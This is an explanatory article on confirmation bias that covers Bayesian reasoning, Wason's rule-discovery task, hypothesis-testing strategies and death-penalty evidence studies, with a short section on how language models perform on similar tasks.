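# Confirmation bias and the acceptance of wrong explanations

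## What confirmation bias is and how it differs from reasonable trust in what one knows

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects. Psychologists usually trace the laboratory work on it to 1960, when Peter Wason asked volunteers to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers. Francis Bacon had already described the tendency in 1620, writing that once the human mind has adopted an opinion, it bends everything else to agree with it. He thought philosophy and the sciences were as prone to this as astrology.

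In the review *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defined the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in ...". Later writers still use this definition, which leaves out memory, though the review also discusses biased recall. Szaszi and Terry include recall in their definition in *Confirmation bias*, an entry for an open-science glossary.

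Nickerson reserved the term "confirmation bias" mainly for cases where people select evidence one-sidedly without noticing. A barrister also gathers evidence for only one side, but does so deliberately as part of the job, and everyone in court knows it, whereas a person with confirmation bias believes the selection is fair. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because an outsider can see what evidence someone gathered but has to guess at the intention.

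Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, use it broadly, proposing that many separately named biases, such as the conviction that bias mainly affects other people, are confirmation bias applied to a basic belief like "I make correct assessments". Others define it more narrowly. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates it from anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first cue because it came first. A doctor with confirmation bias not only clings to a first impression but also orders tests that would support the favoured diagnosis and explains away results that do not.

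### Search, interpretation and memory

The bias can enter when a person decides what to look at. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covered experiments in which people chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. They preferred the supporting information, with a standardised effect size of 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, so the preference is real but far from a refusal to look at the other side. This figure may understate the preference's effect over years. Nickerson reports that Sears and Freedman, two critics of this literature, suggested that people who show little selectivity in a single choice may still arrange their surroundings so that they mostly encounter agreeable information.

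Two people can also give the same evidence different weight, as can one person at different times. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, volunteers watched a sequence of visual signals and estimated their source while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic activity. Halfway through, the experimenters asked for a provisional judgement. After that, signals that agreed with the judgement counted for more in the final estimate. The brain still registered the disagreeing signals precisely, but they had little effect on the answer. People rarely care about the source of signals on a screen, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

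The evidence on memory is more mixed. Nickerson cites mock trials by Pennington and Hastie in which jurors were more likely to "remember" statements that fitted their verdict, including some that nobody had presented at the trial. But *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, a meta-analysis, found that people did not consistently remember agreeable information better. People often study unwelcome material closely, perhaps to argue against it, and remember it fairly well.

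Confirmation bias can affect both which evidence people look for and how they judge it, so correcting the first may not correct the second. For example, a reviewer who reads every dissenting report can still find a flaw in each of them.

### Expecting, favouring and wishing

An engineer's servers begin to crash shortly after an update to a driver, the software through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. The engineer suspects the new driver. This is only an expectation so far, but it is a sensible one, because the driver changed just before the crashes began and new drivers have caused crashes before. Statisticians call the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence the *prior*, and a high prior is not in itself a bias. Physicists rely heavily on their priors. Astronomers have found radio sources that seem to fly apart from a single quasar,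 a very bright and distant galactic core, at more than nine times the speed of light. Nickerson points out that scientists did not therefore abandon the principle that nothing can travel faster than light. They were right to keep it, because the apparent speed is an effect of the angle from which we see the moving material.

Confirmation bias begins when the suspicion changes how the engineer handles the evidence. The engineer searches the logs only for the driver's name, attributes an ambiguous timeout to the driver, and never checks whether machines on the old driver also crash. The engineer can do all this without wanting to blame the driver. Oeberst and Imhoff point to many experiments in which people favoured hypotheses they had no stake in. They also classify cases where background information influences a specialist's judgement as unmotivated confirmation bias.

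Now suppose the engineer wrote the other component under suspicion and would much rather the driver were at fault. Reasoning shaped by such a preference is called motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, people can't accept a conclusion just because they want it. They search memory for facts and rules that would justify it to a neutral onlooker, and accept it only if they find enough. They do not realise that a different wish would have led them to recall different facts and rules.

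It is hard to tell whether people doubt evidence because of what they wish or what they expect. In a 1965 study that Kunda discusses, the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers, but the smokers may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to separate the two explanations in a 1987 experiment, in which volunteers read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, or among women when the article described the risk as mild. The men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women, but the article gave them no reason to fear for their own health. The interpretation depends heavily on that assumption, but it is right to compare people with similar beliefs and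 different stakes.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, tells the engineer how much a new log entry is worth. Take the odds on the claim before the evidence and multiply them by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The product is the new odds. With H for the claim and E for the evidence:

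$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence separates the claim from its rivals only when this ratio is far from one, and such evidence is called *diagnostic*.

Suppose the engineer is 70% sure that the driver caused the crash, then finds a log entry that appears in 80% of crashes caused by the driver and 70% of other crashes. Multiplying the prior odds of 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 8/7 gives new odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of about 73%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 100 such crashes, the driver causes 70, of which 56 show the entry, and something else causes 30, of which 21 show it. The driver is therefore the cause in 56 of the 77 crashes with the entry.

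Finding the predicted entry raised the engineer's confidence by only three percentage points because the rival explanations predicted it almost as strongly. If the figure for the rivals were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same entry would raise that confidence to 95%. Even an entry that fits rather badly can be strong evidence. If it appears in only 20% of driver crashes but in 2% of the others, finding it raises the engineer's confidence to 96%. An explanation gains support from fitting better than its rivals, however well or badly it fits on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this as the core of Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The idea doesn't require priors. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) sets out the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1965 Law of Likelihood, which holds that data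 are better evidence for whichever hypothesis makes them more probable.

A missing entry is also evidence. Without the entry, the engineer's confidence in the driver explanation should have dropped to 61%. Someone who counts the entry as evidence for that explanation but ignores its absence will grow more confident whether or not the explanation is right.

People often ignore how likely the evidence would be under rival explanations. Nickerson describes a problem from the psychologists Doherty and Mynatt, in which a patient with symptoms X and Y has either disease A or disease B. Volunteers know how common X is among people with A and may ask for one more number. Most ask how common Y is among people with A, but they need to know how common X is among people with B to compare the two diseases. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, used Bayes' rule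 as a standard for such judgements and argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is this neglect of the likelihood ratio.

The arithmetic also helps show where trust in what one knows turns into bias. A colleague who starts out 30% sure that the driver is to blame and accepts the same two likelihoods should move to 33%. The two engineers still disagree after reading the same log, and neither has made a mistake. But suppose the first engineer decides that other causes would hardly ever produce the entry, only because he or she is already fairly sure of the driver. The engineer sets that likelihood at 0.2, although past crashes support 0.7, and belief in the driver jumps to 90%. The engineer has counted the original suspicion twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihoods.

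Real cases are less clear-cut, because what people already know should affect which reports they trust. In one experiment, scientists judged a fictitious study less critically when its results supported the dominant hypothesis in their field. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom suggested that these scientists may have believed, perhaps correctly, that investigators who report contrary results tend to use weaker methods. Researchers have used formal models to try to determine when such favouritism is an error, and Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that, under certain assumptions, even choosing sources that agree with one's views minimises the chance of a wrong answer. Nickerson thought it unreasonable to demand that people drop a belief at the first contrary result, since a belief formed over many years may rest on good reasons that they cannot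 state on demand. Nickerson's review also cites experiments in which people kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fraudulent, which is much harder to defend.

### Why technical explanations are exposed

The engineer in the example knew both likelihoods, but in most technical disputes nobody does. Nickerson observed that when many variables interact and causes are obscure, data can be interpreted in many ways, and knowledgeable, well-meaning people can find support for opposite views in the same data. He was writing about politics, but the observation applies equally to crash logs.

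Analysts also choose which numbers to compute. In the nineteenth century Charles Smyth, looking for mathematical relationships hidden in the Great Pyramid, divided its base by the width of a casing stone and got 365, the number of days in a year. A building that size has so many lengths to combine that some results are bound to match something. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, a textbook chapter, repeats a statistician's 1959 version of this point. A keen researcher who combs through a thousand random results from perfect coins will find about fifty that pass the usual 5% test of significance, because chance alone passes it one time in twenty. An analyst may keep trying alternatives until the expected answer appears, and then stop, without ever doing anything that feels dishonest.

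Slow feedback lets the resulting errors last. Physicians bled and purged their patients for centuries. Some patients recovered after treatment, some did not, and some recovered without any. Nickerson argues that recoveries after treatment shaped opinion more than the other outcomes did. In Bayesian terms, physicians had an impression of how often treated patients recovered but no figure for untreated ones. People did not discover until the nineteenth century that patients often recover from certain diseases with or without treatment. Sometimes the evidence that would correct an error is never produced. A college that admits only applicants who meet its requirements cannot find out how the others would have done.

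Most readers cannot repeat the steps behind a technical claim and have to take its sources on trust. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* describes a brief letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which reported that patients who received narcotics seldom became addicted. Many later authors cited it as evidence that opioids were safe, and researchers believe that this contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. The chapter adds that it often takes expertise in a subject to notice that a paper rests on weak citations or claims more than its data allow.

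### What different kinds of study can establish

A single judgement rarely shows that someone is biased, because the person may have had good reasons for it. To detect bias, researchers need either a task with a known right answer or a comparison between groups that differ only in what they expect or only in what they want to be true.

Laboratory puzzles have a known answer, so researchers can see exactly where a search for evidence goes wrong. However, a volunteer working on a number puzzle may not behave like an engineer with failing servers. In experiments on judging evidence, readers see the same method with opposite results, so a difference in their ratings of the method must come from the result. Researchers cannot tell from these experiments alone whether readers are influenced by what they wish were true or by what they already believed, for the reason Kunda gave. In experiments on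 explanations, researchers can vary how an explanation sounds while holding its truth fixed. Theorists use formal models to work out what an ideal reasoner would do with given priors and likelihoods, and therefore which behaviour should count as an error.

Some studies give working experts the same material with different background information, which can show whether training and experience protect them from bias. Records of accidents and mistaken discoveries involve real stakes, which laboratory studies lack, but the people who compile them already know the outcome, and people seldom investigate hunches that proved right. When many teams analyse the same data, the spread of their answers shows how much the results can vary with the teams' choices of method. Finding out whether the teams' expectations influenced those choices requires recording the expectations beforehand. Testing remedies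 requires randomised trials, preferably with problems that look nothing like the training, because people can learn to pass a test for bias and go on reasoning as before.

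## Experiments on how people test a hypothesis

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule. Students wrote down three more numbers and their reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers fitted the rule. They could test as many sets as they liked, but were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, Wason said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The correct rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

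Six students got the rule right the first time. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule.

One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and Wason told her each time that the numbers fitted his rule. She announced that the rule was adding two, since the numbers could "hardly have any other connection". Wason told her she was wrong. She tried 1, 5, 9, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the outer two, which was wrong too. She then tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, all of which fitted, and announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. This restated the rule Wason had just rejected, since both versions say that the numbers are evenly spaced. She tested four more sets and gave up after 45 minutes.

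Every set she tried before her third announcement went up in equal steps, so each one fitted both her idea and the true rule, and she could not learn from a yes which was right. To discover her mistake, she needed a set that broke her own rule and still got a yes, such as 2, 4, 7. A no would not have been enough. For example, 6, 4, 2 gets a no, but someone who believes that the numbers go up in twos would expect that.

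Wason counted how many sets were incompatible with the reasons a student had given and how many were compatible. The six successful students averaged 1.79 incompatible sets for every compatible one, and the 22 who first announced a wrong rule averaged 0.24. The successful students also tested an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while the others tested fewer than four, so patience may explain part of their success. In just over half of cases, the first set a student tried after announcing a wrong rule still fitted the rejected rule.

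Many students did recover, though. Of the thirteen who announced just one wrong rule, ten got the right one next time. But Wason pointed out that in real life there is no authority to tell people that their conclusion is wrong.

### When testing the expected cases works

Wason thought his students were failing to look for evidence against their ideas. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued instead that people tend to run *positive tests*, meaning they test cases where they expect to find the property they are interested in. In a negative test, they expect the property to be absent. Someone who runs only positive tests may still have a serious chance of refuting their hypothesis, depending on how it overlaps with the truth, which the tester doesn't know.

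The table shows, for different true rules, which tests could disprove a student's belief that the numbers go up in twos.

| True rule | The student's hypothesis is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Never | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
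| Consecutive even numbers, ascending | Too broad | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Never |
| Numbers going up in twos | Correct | Never | Never |

The hypothesis and the truth may also have no cases in common, and then any positive test refutes the hypothesis. That can't happen in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both.

Klayman and Ha gave the example of a manufacturer that believes television is the way to advertise its products. If any visual advertising would work, the manufacturer can run television commercials forever without discovering the mistake. But if only prime-time commercials work, running more television commercials will expose the error, while experiments with magazines never will.

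If this account is right, the same habit should do less harm once the overlap changes. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes an experiment by Rossi and colleagues that changed it. The rule was "decreasing numbers", and volunteers were told that 2, 4, 6 did *not* fit. Many guessed that the rule was ascending odd numbers. They still tested sets they expected to fit, such as 3, 5, 7, but now they could learn that their guess was wrong, because the answer was no. More than half found the rule on their first attempt, compared with about 20% in the usual version.

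Positive tests are often the quickest way to find a mistake. Suppose that 50 of the engineer's 1,000 servers are crashing, and the engineer's theory predicts crashes on 50 servers but is right about only 30 of them. If the engineer checks a server that the theory predicts will crash, the chance of finding it running normally is 20 in 50, or 40%. If the engineer checks one of the other 950, the chance of finding a crash is 20 in 950, or about 2%. Each group contains 20 mistakes, but they are much easier to find in the smaller group.

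Klayman and Ha put this in general terms. Write *t* for a case that has the property and *h* for a case that fits the hypothesis. If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as really have the property, then

$$P(\text{not } t \mid h) = P(t \mid \text{not } h) \times \frac{1 - P(t)}{P(t)}$$

The left side is the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and the first term on the right is the chance that a negative test does. A positive test is more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Klayman and Ha argued that this is usually true, since people mostly want to explain fairly rare things, such as diseases.

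The engineer can also start from the servers that have crashed and check whether they fit the theory. Here too, 20 of the 50 would not. Klayman and Ha counted this as another form of positive testing, and it finds the cases that a narrow hypothesis misses. Wason's students could hardly use it because they had one known example and had to invent all the others.

Their hypotheses were also far too narrow for the formula to apply. About a sixth of all sets of three numbers are in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up in twos. Negative tests are worth doing when a hypothesis may be this narrow, or when missing a case would have serious consequences. Klayman and Ha recommended examining people who had tested negative for a dangerous infectious disease.

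McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, follows Klayman in arguing that the students' positive tests were not in themselves a mistake. The students went wrong when they drew conclusions from the answers without allowing for how they had chosen the questions. The sequence 8, 10, 12 is certain to get a yes whether the rule is that the numbers go up in twos or only that they increase. The likelihood ratio between those two rules is therefore one, and a hundred such answers should leave the student no surer which is right.

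### Collecting figures about only one explanation

In the disease problem described earlier, most people asked for a second figure about disease A instead of the matching figure for disease B. Psychologists call this *pseudodiagnosticity*, because people treat a figure as diagnostic when they have nothing to compare it with.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent confirmation bias. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, describe an earlier experiment with 65 medical students who had finished their academic work. Each student had to decide whether a patient with a fever and a rash had disease A or disease B, which were equally common. The students learned that 84% of people with disease A had a rash, and could uncover one of three other percentages. Only the percentage of disease B patients with a rash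 would let them compare the diseases. Eleven of the 65 chose the right percentage in both of two such problems. If they had picked at random, about seven would have done so.

Doherty and colleagues gave 155 psychology students problems like this one. A friend lives in a brick house worth over $100,000, on Street X or Street Y, and 81% of the houses on Street X are worth that much. Which other figure would help most in working out the street? The students were told plainly that the percentages for the two streets need not add up to 100. Without that warning, people might assume that knowing one tells them the other. Across three such problems, 45 students asked for the matching figure for the rival (here, how many houses on Street Y are worth over $100,000). Sixty-nine asked for a second fact about the first option, such as how many houses on Street X are brick, and 41 asked for that second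 fact about the rival. Among students who reached the right conclusion, average confidence was between 66% and 69% whichever figure they had seen, even though only the matching figure let them compare the two options.

People choose much better questions when they see the figures for both hypotheses side by side. In experiments by Skov and Sherman, volunteers had to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. They could see that 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 68% of Gloms and 72% of Fizos have gills. They strongly preferred to ask about features like gurgling, which help tell the two apart. People seem to have trouble mainly with noticing that a figure for the rival hypothesis is missing.

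People don't always choose comparable figures even when they can see them. Doherty and colleagues showed 62 students four pairs of percentages and asked them to pick any four numbers that would convince a sceptical colleague that a creature was a Glom. Thirty-two students picked no complete pair. In an earlier study by the same group, people learned to choose comparable figures only if they found out that their conclusion was wrong and then saw a complete pair.

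As with positive tests, though, the habit sometimes gives the right answer. Another problem described a tree with reddish, oval leaves that was either a Canadian or an American birch. Students knew that Canadian birches had oval leaves. If leaf colour or shape distinguishes the species, asking about the colour of Canadian birch leaves identifies the tree, which is Canadian if those leaves are reddish and American if they aren't. Asking about the shape of American birch leaves might not identify it, because those could be oval too. Most students asked about the Canadian colour. They may have done so out of the same habit that misled them about the houses, since in both problems they preferred a second fact about the first option.

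### Telling people to look for refutations

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) asked volunteers doing the 2-4-6 task to look for evidence against their ideas. The volunteers readily followed the instruction, but it did not make them any more efficient at finding the rule. Introducing the idea of disconfirmation after people had built up a strong hypothesis did not help either. Asking volunteers to work with several hypotheses at every step made them worse at finding the rule.

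Disconfirming evidence can be hard to find even for people who want it. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version*, the rule was that the three numbers must all be different. Volunteers told to disconfirm their hypotheses proposed more sets that broke them, but were not significantly more successful at finding the rule. Nearly any three numbers fit the rule, so to find a set that didn't, they had to think of repeating a number.

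In their last experiment, Tweney and colleagues dramatically raised the success rate by asking people to find two rules, one for "Dax" sets and one for "Med" sets. Dax meant increasing numbers and Med meant everything else, so the answers carried exactly the same information as yes and no. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) puts the usual success rate at about 20% with one rule and over 60% with two. Klayman and Ha noted that people in the Dax and Med version ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They ran positive tests of both rules instead. Because a set they expected to be Med was also one they expected not to be Dax, they could get the evidence they needed without acting against their habit.

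A second hypothesis helps only if it draws attention to a feature that matters to the rule. According to Branchini and colleagues, Gale and Ball found that about 75% of people succeeded when given 6, 4, 2 as an example of Med, but only about 20% did when given 4, 4, 4. The set 6, 4, 2 reverses the direction of 2, 4, 6, and direction is the feature that matters.

Branchini and colleagues then tested a way for people to produce such contrasts themselves. They taught 60 volunteers to list the properties of the first set, write down the opposite of each, and build new sets from the opposites. Within three attempts, 78% of them found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those who had no training. The trained group tested fewer sets than the untrained one, so persistence doesn't explain their success. But the method suits this rule very well, because anyone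 who notices that the numbers ascend and writes down the opposite will soon test a descending set. It may help less with a rule that doesn't involve such an obvious pair of opposites.

### The same tasks with language models

Researchers have recently given these tasks to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, counting a model with and without extended reasoning (long written working before each answer) as two. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted. The three numbers given at the start of each game fitted at least four plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits both "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest". Every model played 80 games.

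Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias with Wason's ratio, dividing the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess by the number that did. Without special instructions, all eleven models ran more tests that fit their guess, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But the ratio can't fully explain success, because when Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used extended reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The researchers accept Klayman and Ha's point that tests that fit a guess can refute it if it is too broad, but they kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules were broad.

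The researchers then tried two remedies from the human studies. One asked the model for both a Dax and a Med rule, and the other told it to build sets with an opposite property. For the six models that used extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two remedies. The other five improved little when told to build opposite sets, and their average success fell from 19% to 13% when they had to find two rules.

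Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests that the models themselves or larger ones had produced under the "opposites" instruction, so that they would search this way without being told. The trained models did better on new number rules and on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. There was also some improvement on problems unlike those in the training. Given five chances to correct wrong answers to problems from a mathematics competition, the smaller model solved 60% of them, up from 33% without the training. A larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

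A model that searches well may still fail to revise its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this by giving models the evidence instead of having them search for it. The researchers generated 900 conversations about invented things with invented names, so that no model could rely on remembered facts. Each conversation began with general rules that allow exceptions, much as "birds fly" allows for penguins. New facts then arrived one at a time, and after each the model had to say whether a conclusion still followed. For cases where a model had just answered yes, the researchers measured how much more often it was right when the next fact supported the conclusion than when the next fact defeated it.

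Nearly all of the nine models showed a gap. On one type of problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time after being shown a defeating fact, and its gap was 94 percentage points. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points, which extended reasoning reduced to about one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap was still 67 points. It correctly labeled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet changed its answer only 20% of the time.

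It isn't clear that all of this is confirmation bias. The right answer was yes after a supporting fact and no after a defeating one, so a model that tended to say yes would show the same gap. The order of the questions also affected the gap. One model had no gap when it first said whether the conclusion followed, but a gap of 26 points when it first said how the new fact affected the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues did not give the problems to people, so we can't compare the gap with a human one. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in either study.

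### Stakes, prior beliefs and made-up rules

Wason's students had no money at stake. Jones and Sugden (2000), in *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*, tested whether people search better when they pay for information and can win money. They adapted another of Wason's puzzles, in which four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number. Most choose A, or A and 4. The correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

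In Jones and Sugden's version, 120 people faced seven such problems. Turning over a card cost an eighth of the reward for judging the statement correctly, and points improved their chance of a cash prize. People still favoured the cards that could confirm the statement, and they counted worthless confirmations in its favour. These errors persisted with experience. With typical cards, the best strategy earned an average of 0.75 of the reward, and calling the statement true without looking earned 0.64. Someone who bought the equivalents of A and 4 could expect at most 0.59, so the information cost more than it was worth. But people may not have noticed such small differences, and larger stakes might have more effect.

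The puzzles also require people both to come up with hypotheses and to test them, and people can fail at either. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but searched differently when they also had to come up with them. Some failures in the 2-4-6 task may therefore come from not thinking of an alternative, rather than from protecting a favourite hypothesis.

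The rules in these puzzles are arbitrary, so volunteers have no long-held belief to defend and no reason to prefer one answer. The puzzles are therefore good evidence that people can become confident of something false without wanting it to be true. For the same reason, we can't use the failure rates to estimate how often engineers or doctors make the same mistake. Wason chose 2, 4, 6 because it suggests rules that are too narrow, whereas people who know a subject may have a fair idea of how common the thing they are explaining is, and so of which tests are likely to expose an error. The experiments also don't test how people treat evidence against a view they have held for years.

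## Experiments on how people judge evidence for and against their views

To learn how people judge evidence when they already have a view, researchers show the same studies to people on both sides of a dispute and compare their reactions.

### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates, asking whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they believed the research supported their view. They then picked 48 students with strong and consistent views, 24 in favour and 24 against.

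Each student read about two studies that Lord and colleagues had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. The other compared rates in 14 states before and after they introduced it. For some students, the comparison of neighbours supported deterrence and the before-and-after comparison did not. For others, the results were swapped. This meant that if supporters and opponents disagreed about which study was better, they could not simply have been disagreeing about methods.

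The students first read a card giving only the first study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the study, what critics had said about it, and how the researchers had replied. For example, critics complained that ten other pairs of states might have given the opposite result, and the researchers answered that they had tried ten other pairs and found much the same. The students rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated the change in their views. They then repeated these steps for the second study.

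Death penalty supporters rated the quality of the study that favoured deterrence at 1.5 on average and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but they rated the one that favoured deterrence much lower, at −2.1 compared with −0.3. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*, which means rating a study as better or more convincing when its result agrees with one's view.

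Lord and colleagues also concluded that the evidence had pushed the two groups further apart, an effect psychologists call *attitude polarization*. The changes that students reported after reading about each study in full added up to a shift of 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty among supporters and 1.7 points further against it among opponents. If mixed evidence does have this effect, then giving inconclusive test results to two engineers who disagree will make them disagree more.

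Someone may think a study is badly done and still become a little less sure of the view it contradicts. So we can't tell from ratings of a study's quality whether it changed anyone's mind.

The students' first reactions did not fit the idea of polarization either, because both groups reported moving in the same direction. After seeing only the result of the study that favoured deterrence, supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points. After seeing only the result of the other study, supporters reported moving 0.7 points away from it and opponents 0.9 points. The two groups reported moving in opposite directions only after they had read the details and the criticisms. By then, supporters who had read about the study against deterrence reported moving 0.7 points towards the death penalty.

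The criticisms may have given students reasons to dismiss a result they had at first accepted. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied this step more closely in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would also predict this, since people need to find some justification before they can reject an unwelcome claim. But people who only expect a claim to be false would also have reason to check it more carefully.

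### What happened when researchers varied the evidence

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with a crucial addition. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and chose those with clear and consistent views on the death penalty. In all, 287 supporters and 396 opponents took part. Guess and Coppock used the original descriptions of the studies, with small changes such as newer dates, and also wrote versions with inconclusive results. They then randomly assigned each person to read one of six pairs of studies:

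- two studies that favoured deterrence
- one that favoured it and one that was inconclusive
- one that favoured it and one against it
- two that were inconclusive
- one against it and one that was inconclusive
- two against it

Guess and Coppock analysed the answers of the 118 people who, like the Stanford students, read one study on each side. They used the same method as Lord and colleagues and found similar ratings. The table shows how many points higher people rated the study that agreed with them.

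| Who rated the studies, and on what | Students, 1979 | Online volunteers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, on quality | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters, on how convincing the study was | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents, on quality | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Opponents, on how convincing the study was | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Like the students, these 118 people *reported* moving apart, and by more than the students had. Supporters said they had become 2.6 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points less favourable. If Guess and Coppock had relied only on these reports, they would have had good reason to agree with Lord and colleagues.

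When Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different pairs of studies, they found that both supporters and opponents of the death penalty had moved towards the evidence. Before and after the reading, everyone rated how sure they were that the death penalty reduces crime, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence, instead of two against it, raised this rating by an estimated one point or so in both groups. Support for the death penalty itself moved less. The same difference in reading raised it by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the figure for opponents was too small to distinguish from chance.

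People also responded more to studies that contradicted their views than to studies that agreed with them. Each study against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by about 0.36 points, while each study in favour raised it by 0.12. Opponents moved 0.31 points for each study in favour and 0.20 for each study against. This may not mean that people found unwelcome evidence more persuasive, since someone who starts near one end of a seven-point scale has little room to move further in that direction.

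### Why the original experiment seemed to show polarization

All 48 Stanford students read one study on each side of the death penalty debate, so the experiment had no comparison group. They also spent the session thinking and writing about the death penalty, which might have changed the views they reported even if the studies had no effect. To measure a study's effect on supporters' views, researchers need to compare them with similar supporters who read something else.

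The students also had to judge for themselves how much their views had changed. To do this accurately, they would have to remember how strongly they had felt before the experiment and compare that with how they felt now. A supporter who has just spent half an hour defending the death penalty may sincerely report favouring it more, yet give the same answer as before when asked for an opinion. Guess and Coppock's volunteers reported moving apart, but their answers to the same question before and after the reading did not show the same pattern.

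Other researchers had already noticed the problem with self-reports. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) describes four studies using essays on two controversial issues. Participants showed substantial biased assimilation, and those who showed more of it tended to report more change in their views. On the death penalty, participants reported that their views had moved further apart. But Guess and Coppock note that no replication comparing people's views before and after the experiment has found polarization.

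Random assignment can correct for unreliable self-reports too. Suppose that supporters always overstate their shift towards the death penalty by two points, whatever they read. Those who read two studies in favour might report moving three points towards it, and those who read two against might report moving one point towards it. Both groups seem to have become more extreme, but the two-point difference between them comes from the evidence, because the overstatement is the same in both groups and cancels out. Guess and Coppock compared their randomly assigned groups and reached the same conclusion with self-reports as with direct measurements.

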